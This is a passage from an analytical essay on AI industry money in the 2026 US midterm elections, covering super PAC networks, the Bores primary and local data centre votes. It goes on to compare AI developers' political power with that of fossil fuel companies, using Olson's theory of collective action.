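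Its main rival, Public First, wants binding safety rules for frontier developers. The network centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $40 million. Filings that Koltai examined show that the nonprofit sent $24.3 million to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

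Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for elections. If the nonprofit has kept to that, the $24.3 million came from other donors, and the public does not know who most of them are. But the restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for public education can put more of its other donations into elections.

Many ads from the Leading the Future and Public First networks never mentioned AI, so voters would often not have known that it had anything to do with them. With Leading the Future's money, Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA" (Donald Trump's movement), while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

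Several smaller groups want to make AI industry money a liability for any politician who benefits from it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes two of them. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies and on unions of teachers and professors, while Tomorrow Together has a leader from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. QuitGPT's boycott campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, asks politicians to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's money and lists more than 50 organisations as allies. On the industry's side, a newer group called Innovation Council Action pledged around $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026).

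### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI election money run from $72 million to more than $180 million, and another well-known figure, $250 million, comes from the technology writer Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). These figures mostly measure different things. In *Tech Influence Watch*, her database of crypto and AI money, White warns that donations, cash in hand and spending are the same money at three stages and should not be added together. By mid-August, for example, AI super PACs had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races, according to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

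| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI groups together | White |
| More than $180 million | Donations to AI super PACs and nonprofits, by September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from White's database |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs for and against candidates, by 6 November | Gage, from a tracker run by the publication Transformer |

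Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, leaving about $80 million for AI, which almost exactly matches the third figure in the table. The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million is probably because the trackers include different groups. Post-election reports were not due until 3 December, so both numbers may rise. Campaign Legal Center's total is much larger because it includes nonprofits and unspent money. Leading the Future alone finished with more than $20 million in the bank.

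The groups themselves claim higher totals than the filings show. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check Public First Action's figure because the nonprofit does not publish who gave how much.

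According to the Transformer tracker, super PACs that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, while the industry's spent $27.9 million. These figures leave out a good deal, and a dispute over Leading the Future's payments suggests how much.

Federal law requires super PACs to report whom they pay. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the group's May complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which alleges that Think Big and American Mission hid their real suppliers behind shell companies. Each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to a separate Delaware corporation. The two corporations registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October, American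 Mission had paid $17.4 million to one and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to the other, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

The complaint concerns where the super PACs' money went, and does not accuse them of hiding their donors. The suppliers matter because super PACs are not allowed to coordinate with candidates, and a consultant who works for both is one sign of possible coordination. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The commission has too few members to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on it.

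The two sums add up to $38.7 million, well above the $27.9 million that the tracker attributes to the whole industry side. The tracker counts only spending that groups report for or against particular candidates, whereas the Delaware companies also charged for consulting. The industry may therefore have been outspent by less than the tracker shows, although its opponents have overheads too.

### The fight over Alex Bores

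The most expensive contest for both networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the party's nominee was almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, its top target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he came second to Micah Lasher.

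By one count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race for this one House seat, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

The result doesn't clearly show what industry money can do, because Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, according to Fortune (2026). Adding Bloomberg's money to Leading the Future's brings the spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, somewhat more than Public First spent. We can't tell from either comparison how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away.

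Leading the Future also did not get an opponent of regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety himself, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A network that cared only about how Manhattan's next member of Congress would vote had little reason to spend $8 million to influence the choice between these candidates. White suggested a better explanation before the vote in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She said one junior member of Congress would not have much effect on AI law, but the super PACs were "sending a message to other candidates" who might support stricter rules.

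### What happened in November

After the primaries, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared election filings with independent race ratings and found that 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, including about $2.3 million (31 per cent) on competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million in all.

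Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI. That is plausible, but ordinary campaign strategy would have favored the same spending choices. A few million dollars can decide a low-turnout primary but may go unnoticed in a Senate race where the parties spend many times as much. A group that wants friends in both parties also has reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress.

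Leading the Future made one large exception, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, in South Carolina's Senate race. It spent $4.8 million according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the filings in the Transformer tracker. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. The table lists the races Gage singles out for the two networks, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

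| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future supported | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
| Public First supported | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) won | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won; Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost |

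All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Party was a much better guide to the result than which AI network supported the candidate. Moskowitz and Singer ran in the same district, where Leading the Future's choice did better than Public First's. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047.

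Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. The total is 11 if Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, is counted once for each group. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which may explain some of the losses.

### How safe seats inflate a win rate

A political group can have an impressive record without changing any result, as the crypto industry's super PACs have shown. The largest, Fairshake, said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) divided its races by how close forecasters had expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. On her figures, which cover one race fewer, the overall rate is

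(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 = 91 per cent.

Fairshake won 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 per cent. If it had lost all 18, it could still have claimed an overall win rate of 80 per cent (74 of 92). It could also have raised its overall rate to 96 per cent by giving small sums to another 100 candidates who were sure to win.

Counting dollars instead of races removes most of this effect, because a group spends little on each safe seat. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it supporting candidates who lost. The worst loss was in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. Fairshake had claimed credit for defeating him in 2024.

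Money spent on a safe seat can still benefit the donor, because the winner may be grateful and may sit on a committee that matters to the donor. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively decides the seat, and it can be hard-fought, as Manhattan's was in June. Crypto groups did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million supported winners.

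Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so any overall win rate it quotes will also need to be adjusted for easy wins. Its critics' record of 11 wins out of 11 has a similar flaw. They did not choose candidates who were certain to win, but opposing Republicans in 2026 made them more likely to be on the winning side.

### Votes on data centers

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry, by Gage's count. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

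These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the races for Congress, because zoning measures have no party label on the ballot. But the towns that voted are not a random sample of American towns, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where many people already object to a project.

National polls lean the same way. In a Gallup poll, 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life, according to Campaign Legal Center. In Politico's polling, support for a data center within three miles of people's homes fell from 37 per cent in January to 24 per cent by late summer, while opposition rose from 28 to 41 per cent.

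In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about AI models and how many about electricity bills. Another poll, of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, and people tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote, especially when the pollster has just brought it up.

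Politicians evidently believed the mood was real. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data center projects their own leaders had courted. Democrats and their allies ran ads about "tech accountability" in 136 federal and governors' races, after mentioning Big Tech in only two ads between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Tech Oversight campaigns for such messages and counts them generously, including an ad that tied Nevada's governor to donors such as Elon Musk, but the increase is too large to be explained by generous counting alone.

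### Did the public beat the industry?

Two political scientists have tried to explain when a diffuse public can defeat an organised industry, an outcome that is hard to account for under Olson's theory.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Voters rarely thought about takeovers, and organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed this to the managers' skill at lobbying and politicians' deference to them, more than to campaign donations. Once the public starts to watch an issue, politicians have a reason to follow voters, and those advantages help managers much less.

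Gunnar Trumbull disagreed with Olson more directly in *Strength in Numbers* (2012). He studied policy on consumer credit, medicines, farming and retailing, and concluded that diffuse interests often win. He argued that organising people is less of an obstacle than Olson thought, and that convincing lawmakers a demand is legitimate is harder. Activists, regulators and sometimes companies do this by forming a coalition around a story about how the demand serves the public interest, such as by protecting people from harm.

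Culpepper's argument fits much of what has happened to AI policy. The Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws after a public fight, whereas California lawmakers cut the audits from SB 53 late in the session, when few people were watching. The argument also helps explain why the super PAC ads never mentioned AI. A donor with an unpopular cause would rather help a friendly candidate win on another issue and raise the cause once the candidate is in office. If donations were never the main source of business power, a bad election may hurt AI companies less than their critics hope.

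Trumbull's argument fits the data center votes, which brought together environmentalists, people worried about jobs, and conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley. But it is much less clear that the public beat the industry in the election as a whole.

One reason the Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost is that 2026 was an extremely good year for Democrats. Big donors also did badly in races that had little to do with AI. According to Gioino's *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (2026), Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own campaigns. Republicans backed by Public First, which wanted stricter AI rules, mostly lost too. If anger about AI had decided these races, they should have done noticeably better than the Republicans backed by Leading the Future. Public First's Republicans won one race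 in five and Leading the Future's won none in three, which is far too few cases to show a difference.

The side that wanted regulation reported spending about 60 per cent more than the industry's side, and Anthropic was the largest known donor to the nonprofit behind that side's biggest network. This is consistent with Trumbull's account, in which coalitions often include companies. But a coalition that depends on one of the firms it wants to regulate is poor evidence that the public can organise for itself. The 2026 elections look more like the lobbying battles that Baumgartner studied, with rich organisations on both sides, than like a contest between industry and a public without money. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with their union members and Democratic donors, are closer to the coalitions Trumbull described.

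The data center votes raise a different problem, because the people who live beside a data center have a concentrated interest. Suppose a project would earn its owner $100 million and cost each of 400 nearby households $20,000 in noise, disruption and lost property value. Each household has good reason to go to meetings and knock on doors, whereas Olson's typical consumer had $10 at stake and no reason to act. The households would lose $8 million in total, far less than the owner would gain, but the owner has no vote in the town. In Wilson's terms this is interest-group politics, and the neighbours can win even when the project would do more good than harm.

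The risk that a frontier model might help somebody build a weapon is spread over everyone, so no town has a particular reason to campaign about it. A person who votes against a data center may have no opinion about whether developers should hire outside auditors. Voters could therefore pay close attention to data centers while the rules for frontier models remain a quiet issue, the kind on which Culpepper expects business to win. The exit poll is not enough to tell whether this happened. Candidates sometimes connected the two issues, as in the ads that warned about AI's dangers, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption.

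Finally, a super PAC can lose a race and still influence other legislators. If even an occasional legislator faces an $8 million campaign, the rest will consider that they could face one too. After Brown's defeat in 2024, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". A lawmaker who believed that might have dropped a bill without hearing from a lobbyist. This kind of deterrence doesn't show up in election results and leaves little evidence elsewhere, since nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

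The threat of AI money only works if lawmakers believe it, and the November results made it less believable. Brown returned to the Senate, and Andrews attacked her opponent for having AI backing. Wiener won a seat in Congress after writing two of the best-known AI safety bills in the country. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future disagrees and says it will return for the 2028 elections.

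Bores lost, but he said that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and he may be right. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law without facing a comparable campaign. A cautious state legislator could conclude from the Manhattan race that it is safe enough to vote for an AI bill, or even co-sponsor it, but not to write one.

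## Are AI developers better placed to shape rules than fossil fuel companies were?

AI developers are better placed to shape technical rules about their own models, because there are few developers and they know things that regulators don't. They are worse placed in a fight that voters care about. When fossil fuel companies first opposed limits on emissions, around 1990, they had workers, tax-dependent regions and whole governments on their side, and they still do. The table gives a judgement on seven factors, but some matter much more than others, so adding up the rows would not settle the question.

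| Factor | Which industry it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | AI | Moderately |
| Money available | AI | Slightly |
| Allies | Fossil fuels | Strongly |
| Assets at risk | Fossil fuels | Moderately |
| Knowledge that regulators need | AI | Strongly |
| Governments' own stake | Fossil fuels | Strongly worldwide, slightly in the United States |
| Age of political relationships | Fossil fuels | Moderately |

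### Few firms and a lot of money

Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 32 producers accounted for more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, down from 36 a year earlier. The figures come from the Carbon Majors database, which counts emissions from a company's own operations and from burning the fuel it sells, according to InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database*.

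The people who burn the fuel are far more numerous. *Two-thirds of global warming since 1990 caused by world's 'wealthiest 10%'* (Tandon, 2025) describes a study that found the wealthiest tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, caused 65 per cent of the warming between 1990 and 2020. The same tonne of carbon dioxide can therefore be attributed to both the oil company that sold the fuel and the driver who burned it, but only the company has much reason to hire a lobbyist.

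Even so, 32 is a large number of companies to organise, and states own 16 of the 20 biggest emitters. The top five investor-owned companies (ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP) accounted for only 5.5 per cent of emissions in 2024.

AI sales are much more concentrated than fossil fuel sales. In one survey, 100 executives at large companies expected OpenAI to take 53 per cent of spending on AI models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, The Decoder reported. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic first in 2025, with 40 per cent of the business market, ahead of OpenAI with 27 per cent and Google with 21 per cent, according to Aigazine. Each survey came from an investor in the company it ranked first, so neither is a good guide to who leads. But in both, the top three companies account for nearly nine-tenths of the total.

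That lead may not last, because other companies have enough hardware to compete with the leading developers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

Having few companies in an industry helps them cooperate only if they want the same thing. Most big oil companies opposed binding emission limits in the 1990s, whereas Google and Meta supported the ban on state AI laws and Anthropic fought it. For AI companies, the main advantage of being large in a small industry may be that each can afford to lobby alone.

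Oil companies earn more than the specialist AI developers. ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and TotalEnergies made $56.3 billion in adjusted net income in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five Oil Majors Report $56.3 Billion in Q3 Adjusted Net Income* (2026). The quarter was exceptional because wars had raised fuel prices, and ExxonMobil and Chevron together earned more than twice as much as a year earlier.

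In the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.95 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, and had made an operating profit in only one of the previous six quarters (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and "remains far off from profitability", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

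AI developers can raise money from investors instead. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). That is more than the five oil companies earned in the quarter. OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

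However, investors can change their minds. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before.

In TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch research group, says AI firms use the same tactics as oil and tobacco companies but are "just the wealthiest companies in the world". The point about wealth fits Google and Microsoft better than OpenAI.

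The difference in wealth matters less than it seems, because companies of this size can easily afford political influence. The six technology companies that Issue One tracks spent on federal lobbying at a rate of about $73 million a year in the first half of 2026. ExxonMobil earned that much in less than half a day in the third quarter.

### Who would defend the industry?

A rule that hurts a fossil fuel company also hurts many other people. Miners and drillers may lose their jobs, and the towns where they live may lose their main employer. Some governments rely on revenue from fossil fuels, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. These people vote, and their representatives can hold up a bill, as Democrats from coal states helped do to cap and trade in 2009.

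Most households also buy fossil fuels. Chapman (2026), in *ExxonMobil and Chevron top Q3 estimates on higher prices and strong output*, reported that by late October 2026 petrol cost American drivers about 38 per cent more than a year earlier and diesel 71 per cent more, and that some state officials were offering breaks from fuel taxes. Drivers who dislike oil companies may still punish a politician who makes fuel more expensive.

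AI developers have richer but fewer allies than fossil fuel companies had. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. These suppliers need their customers to keep growing. Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure as of 30 September, MarketWatch reported, so a rule that badly damaged Anthropic would also threaten some of its suppliers' future sales. Some of Anthropic's partners also own shares in the company. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

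Customers might also help AI developers shape rules. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 1,000 companies each spend over $1 million a year on Anthropic's Claude models, and cites a forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026. But most users would probably not notice if OpenAI had to hire an auditor, whereas a fuel tax raises the price of every tank of petrol.

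The AI industry's political influence is weakest at the local level. The political scientist Charles Thibout told AFP that leaders like to be seen with AI executives partly because they hope to attract some of the industry's spending to their regions. But a finished data center employs few people, and in November 2026 voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local measures. No data center yet has support comparable to that of a coal mine, which has a union and a town that depends on it.

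### What could a rule make worthless?

Climate policy threatens fossil fuel companies because it has to reduce how much of their product people burn. Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) calculates that existing oil, gas and coal projects would emit nearly seven times as much carbon as the world can still release and limit warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that limit, governments would have to close the projects with about six-sevenths of their carbon still in the ground.

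Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels. The multiple is so high partly because little of the carbon budget for 1.5°C is left, and a 2°C limit would strand much less. But under either limit, owners would lose oil fields and coal plants that have few other uses.

Regulation threatens AI companies' physical assets less than it threatens those of fossil fuel companies. A company barred from releasing a dangerous model can use the same chips to run a safer one. Models lose value quickly with or without regulation, because better ones replace them.

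AI companies could lose mostly profit they have not yet made. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), although it had made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic must also pay $69.8 billion of its computing commitments by the end of September 2027, which is more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. If a rule stopped its sales from growing, its revenue would not cover those payments, let alone salaries.

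AI developers therefore have a strong reason to resist rules that would slow their growth. But a safety rule can leave an AI company's main business intact, while a strict enough climate rule would shut down an oil company's main business.

Valuable assets also give an industry power that doesn't depend on lobbyists, because officials are reluctant to damage something important to the economy. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* calls this structural power. Oil companies have long had it, and AI companies are acquiring it as more savers and pension funds own their shares.

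### Who knows what regulators need to know?

Universities and public agencies did most of the research on global warming, so governments did not depend on ExxonMobil for it. The company could cast doubt on the science but could not keep it from officials. It had more of an information advantage on the cost of cutting emissions.

The factor that most favours AI companies is their early access to information about a model's risks, not just about the cost of reducing them. They are the first to study a new model, and before release they may be the only ones. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided that it is safe enough.

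Politicians have sometimes treated this knowledge as a reason to defer to the companies. When AI executives visited the White House in 2023, President Biden asked them to "educate us as to what you think is most needed" (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026, *The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech*).

Kherroubi Garcia objects that knowing how to build AI doesn't mean understanding its effects on society. Economists can study what AI does to jobs, and teachers can see what it does to homework, without help from OpenAI. Developers' advantage is greatest for rules about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon.

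### Governments with their own reasons

In much of the world, governments own the fossil fuel industry, so it does not need to capture them. The five largest emitters in 2024 were Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom. All are state-controlled, and together they accounted for 18 per cent of emissions, according to Inside Climate News.

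At the UN climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan to agree on a roadmap away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and other producers opposed it. Brazil has since produced its own roadmap, which describes the transition as "urgent, inevitable and, yet, possible" (Dunne, 2026, *What is in the global 'roadmap' for transitioning away from fossil fuels?*), but Brazil cannot make Saudi Arabia follow it.

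Even governments that don't own an oil company worry about oil supply. The war with Iran has blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas. In October 2026, the Group of Seven rich democracies said they would release 100 million barrels of oil and fuel, and President Trump announced a deal to buy diesel from Russia. Shortages like this encourage officials to support drilling, but they can also make electric cars and wind farms look safer than imported oil.

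No state owns a leading American AI developer. The US government's interest in these companies comes mainly from its rivalry with China, which they regularly cite when they ask for lighter rules. That argument has helped them, but it also gives officials who think AI is vital to national security a reason to control the technology, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

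Fossil fuel companies have also had much longer to win political allies. The American Petroleum Institute dates from 1919, and a tax break that Congress created for oil producers in 1926 still exists for smaller ones. Kherroubi Garcia reports that more than 5,000 fossil fuel lobbyists attended UN climate summits between 2021 and 2024.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic only in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic can hire people who already know Washington, and Google and Microsoft have had lobbyists there for decades. But no generation of legislators has yet grown up in towns that depend on the AI industry.

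But because the industry is young, there are few binding rules on frontier AI yet, which gives the companies the defender's advantage that Baumgartner described. Oil companies had the same advantage when climate change first became a political issue.

### Would one company pay for the whole campaign?

Olson's condition, F > C/V, describes when one member of a group will pay for everyone. It is possible to apply it roughly to both industries. F × V is what the campaign is worth to the company that pays. If the company would lose L under a new rule, and the campaign reduces the rule's chance of passing by Δp, the campaign is worth L × Δp to it. The condition then becomes

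Δp > C/L.

This version doesn't require deciding who belongs to the group, because counting more beneficiaries would raise V and lower F by the same factor, leaving the company's own gain unchanged.

For oil, C can be $200 million a year. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* gives this as the minimum that BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total spend on climate lobbying. It is about nine times Brulle's yearly average for federal climate lobbying by the whole American fossil fuel industry, so it must include spending in other countries or on other kinds of work.

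For AI, $73 million a year in federal lobbying plus the $180 million donated to AI super PACs and similar groups comes to $253 million. This is a deliberate overestimate, since it includes lobbying on other subjects and money from both sides of the AI debate.

Nobody knows what a future rule would cost, so the table uses a range from $50 million to $5 billion a year for one company. The top figure is a tenth of OpenAI's annual sales at their November rate. The calculation assumes that the rule would last ten years and that one year of campaigning decides whether it passes.

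| Cost of the rule to one company | Reduction in its chances that would justify oil's $200 million | Reduction that would justify AI's $253 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million a year | 40 percentage points | 51 percentage points |
| $500 million a year | 4 points | 5 points |
| $5 billion a year | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying cut the Waxman–Markey bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points. If a campaign could cut another rule's chances by the same amount, a single oil company would gain by paying for the whole campaign whenever the rule would cost it more than $154 million a year. The equivalent threshold for an AI company is $195 million, or 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A member of the public would need almost $2 billion at stake for paying to be worthwhile.

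Both industries therefore meet Olson's condition for any rule that would seriously hurt them, but not for a rule that costs them little. If SB 53 costs a developer $5 million a year, or $50 million over a decade, the developer would lose money by spending $253 million to stop it, even if success were certain. A trade association could still oppose such a rule for much less.

The result depends on how often the campaign must be repeated and whether lost share value is counted. If companies had to repeat the campaign every year for ten years, each figure in the table would be ten times as high, and only a rule that cost billions would justify one company paying for all of it. But a rule that reduced Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would cost its shareholders $15 billion, enough to justify paying for the whole AI campaign if the campaign lowered the rule's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage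 points.

Olson's condition explains why both industries are well organised, but they meet it to such a similar degree that it can't explain which has more influence. Their allies and their control of information better predict which policy disputes they will win.

### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that people disagree much more about the harm AI does, and that the worst of it may never happen. Scientists can attribute warming to particular companies. In *Centuries of global heating from Carbon Majors*, Henrie (2026) ran a climate model to 2500 with and without the emissions of 178 producers, and attributed the difference in warming to them. Their past emissions caused more warming in a low-emissions future than in a high-emissions one, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide has less effect when the air already contains a lot of it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for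 the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe.

The harms of AI are less established than those of fossil fuels, but that does not make AI companies less powerful. Most climate damage was also still in the future in 1989, and the Global Climate Coalition used the uncertainty to argue for delay. Uncertainty about a risk helps anyone who wants to delay action, though it also makes capture harder to prove because the public interest is less clear. Some alleged harms of AI are also no longer hypothetical. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame partly on ChatGPT.

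AI companies have also publicised the dangers of their products, while oil companies played down theirs. Altman asked senators to introduce licensing for AI, whereas ExxonMobil's chief executives disparaged climate models. Anthropic has gone further by changing how it is governed.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. No big oil company has a comparable arrangement.

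Candour about a general danger is useful to the public, but it does not commit a company to any particular rule, as Altman's later opposition to government approval of new models shows. Warnings can also make a company more influential, because officials tend to seek advice from people who seem to understand the threat. Anthropic's directors have a lot of discretion because they must balance several interests. The company must also find $447.5 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030. Its unusual structure may make it lobby differently from an oil company, but there is little evidence yet of how the board behaves when safety and revenue conflict.

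AI could bring large benefits to almost everyone, including better medicines and cheaper expert advice. If strict rules delayed those benefits, the public would lose too, so a company that opposed the rules might be serving the public interest as well as its own.

Fossil fuels also had widespread benefits, heating homes and making travel cheap for billions of people. In both cases, the benefits of the product are a poor guide to the benefits of leaving it unregulated. Requiring an audit might delay the next AI model by a few weeks, but it does not stop anyone from using AI to look for a new drug. A cap on emissions, by contrast, works by making people burn less fuel. Because the public would usually have to give up less for AI safety rules than for climate policy, the promise of widespread benefits is a weaker argument for AI companies than it was for oil companies.
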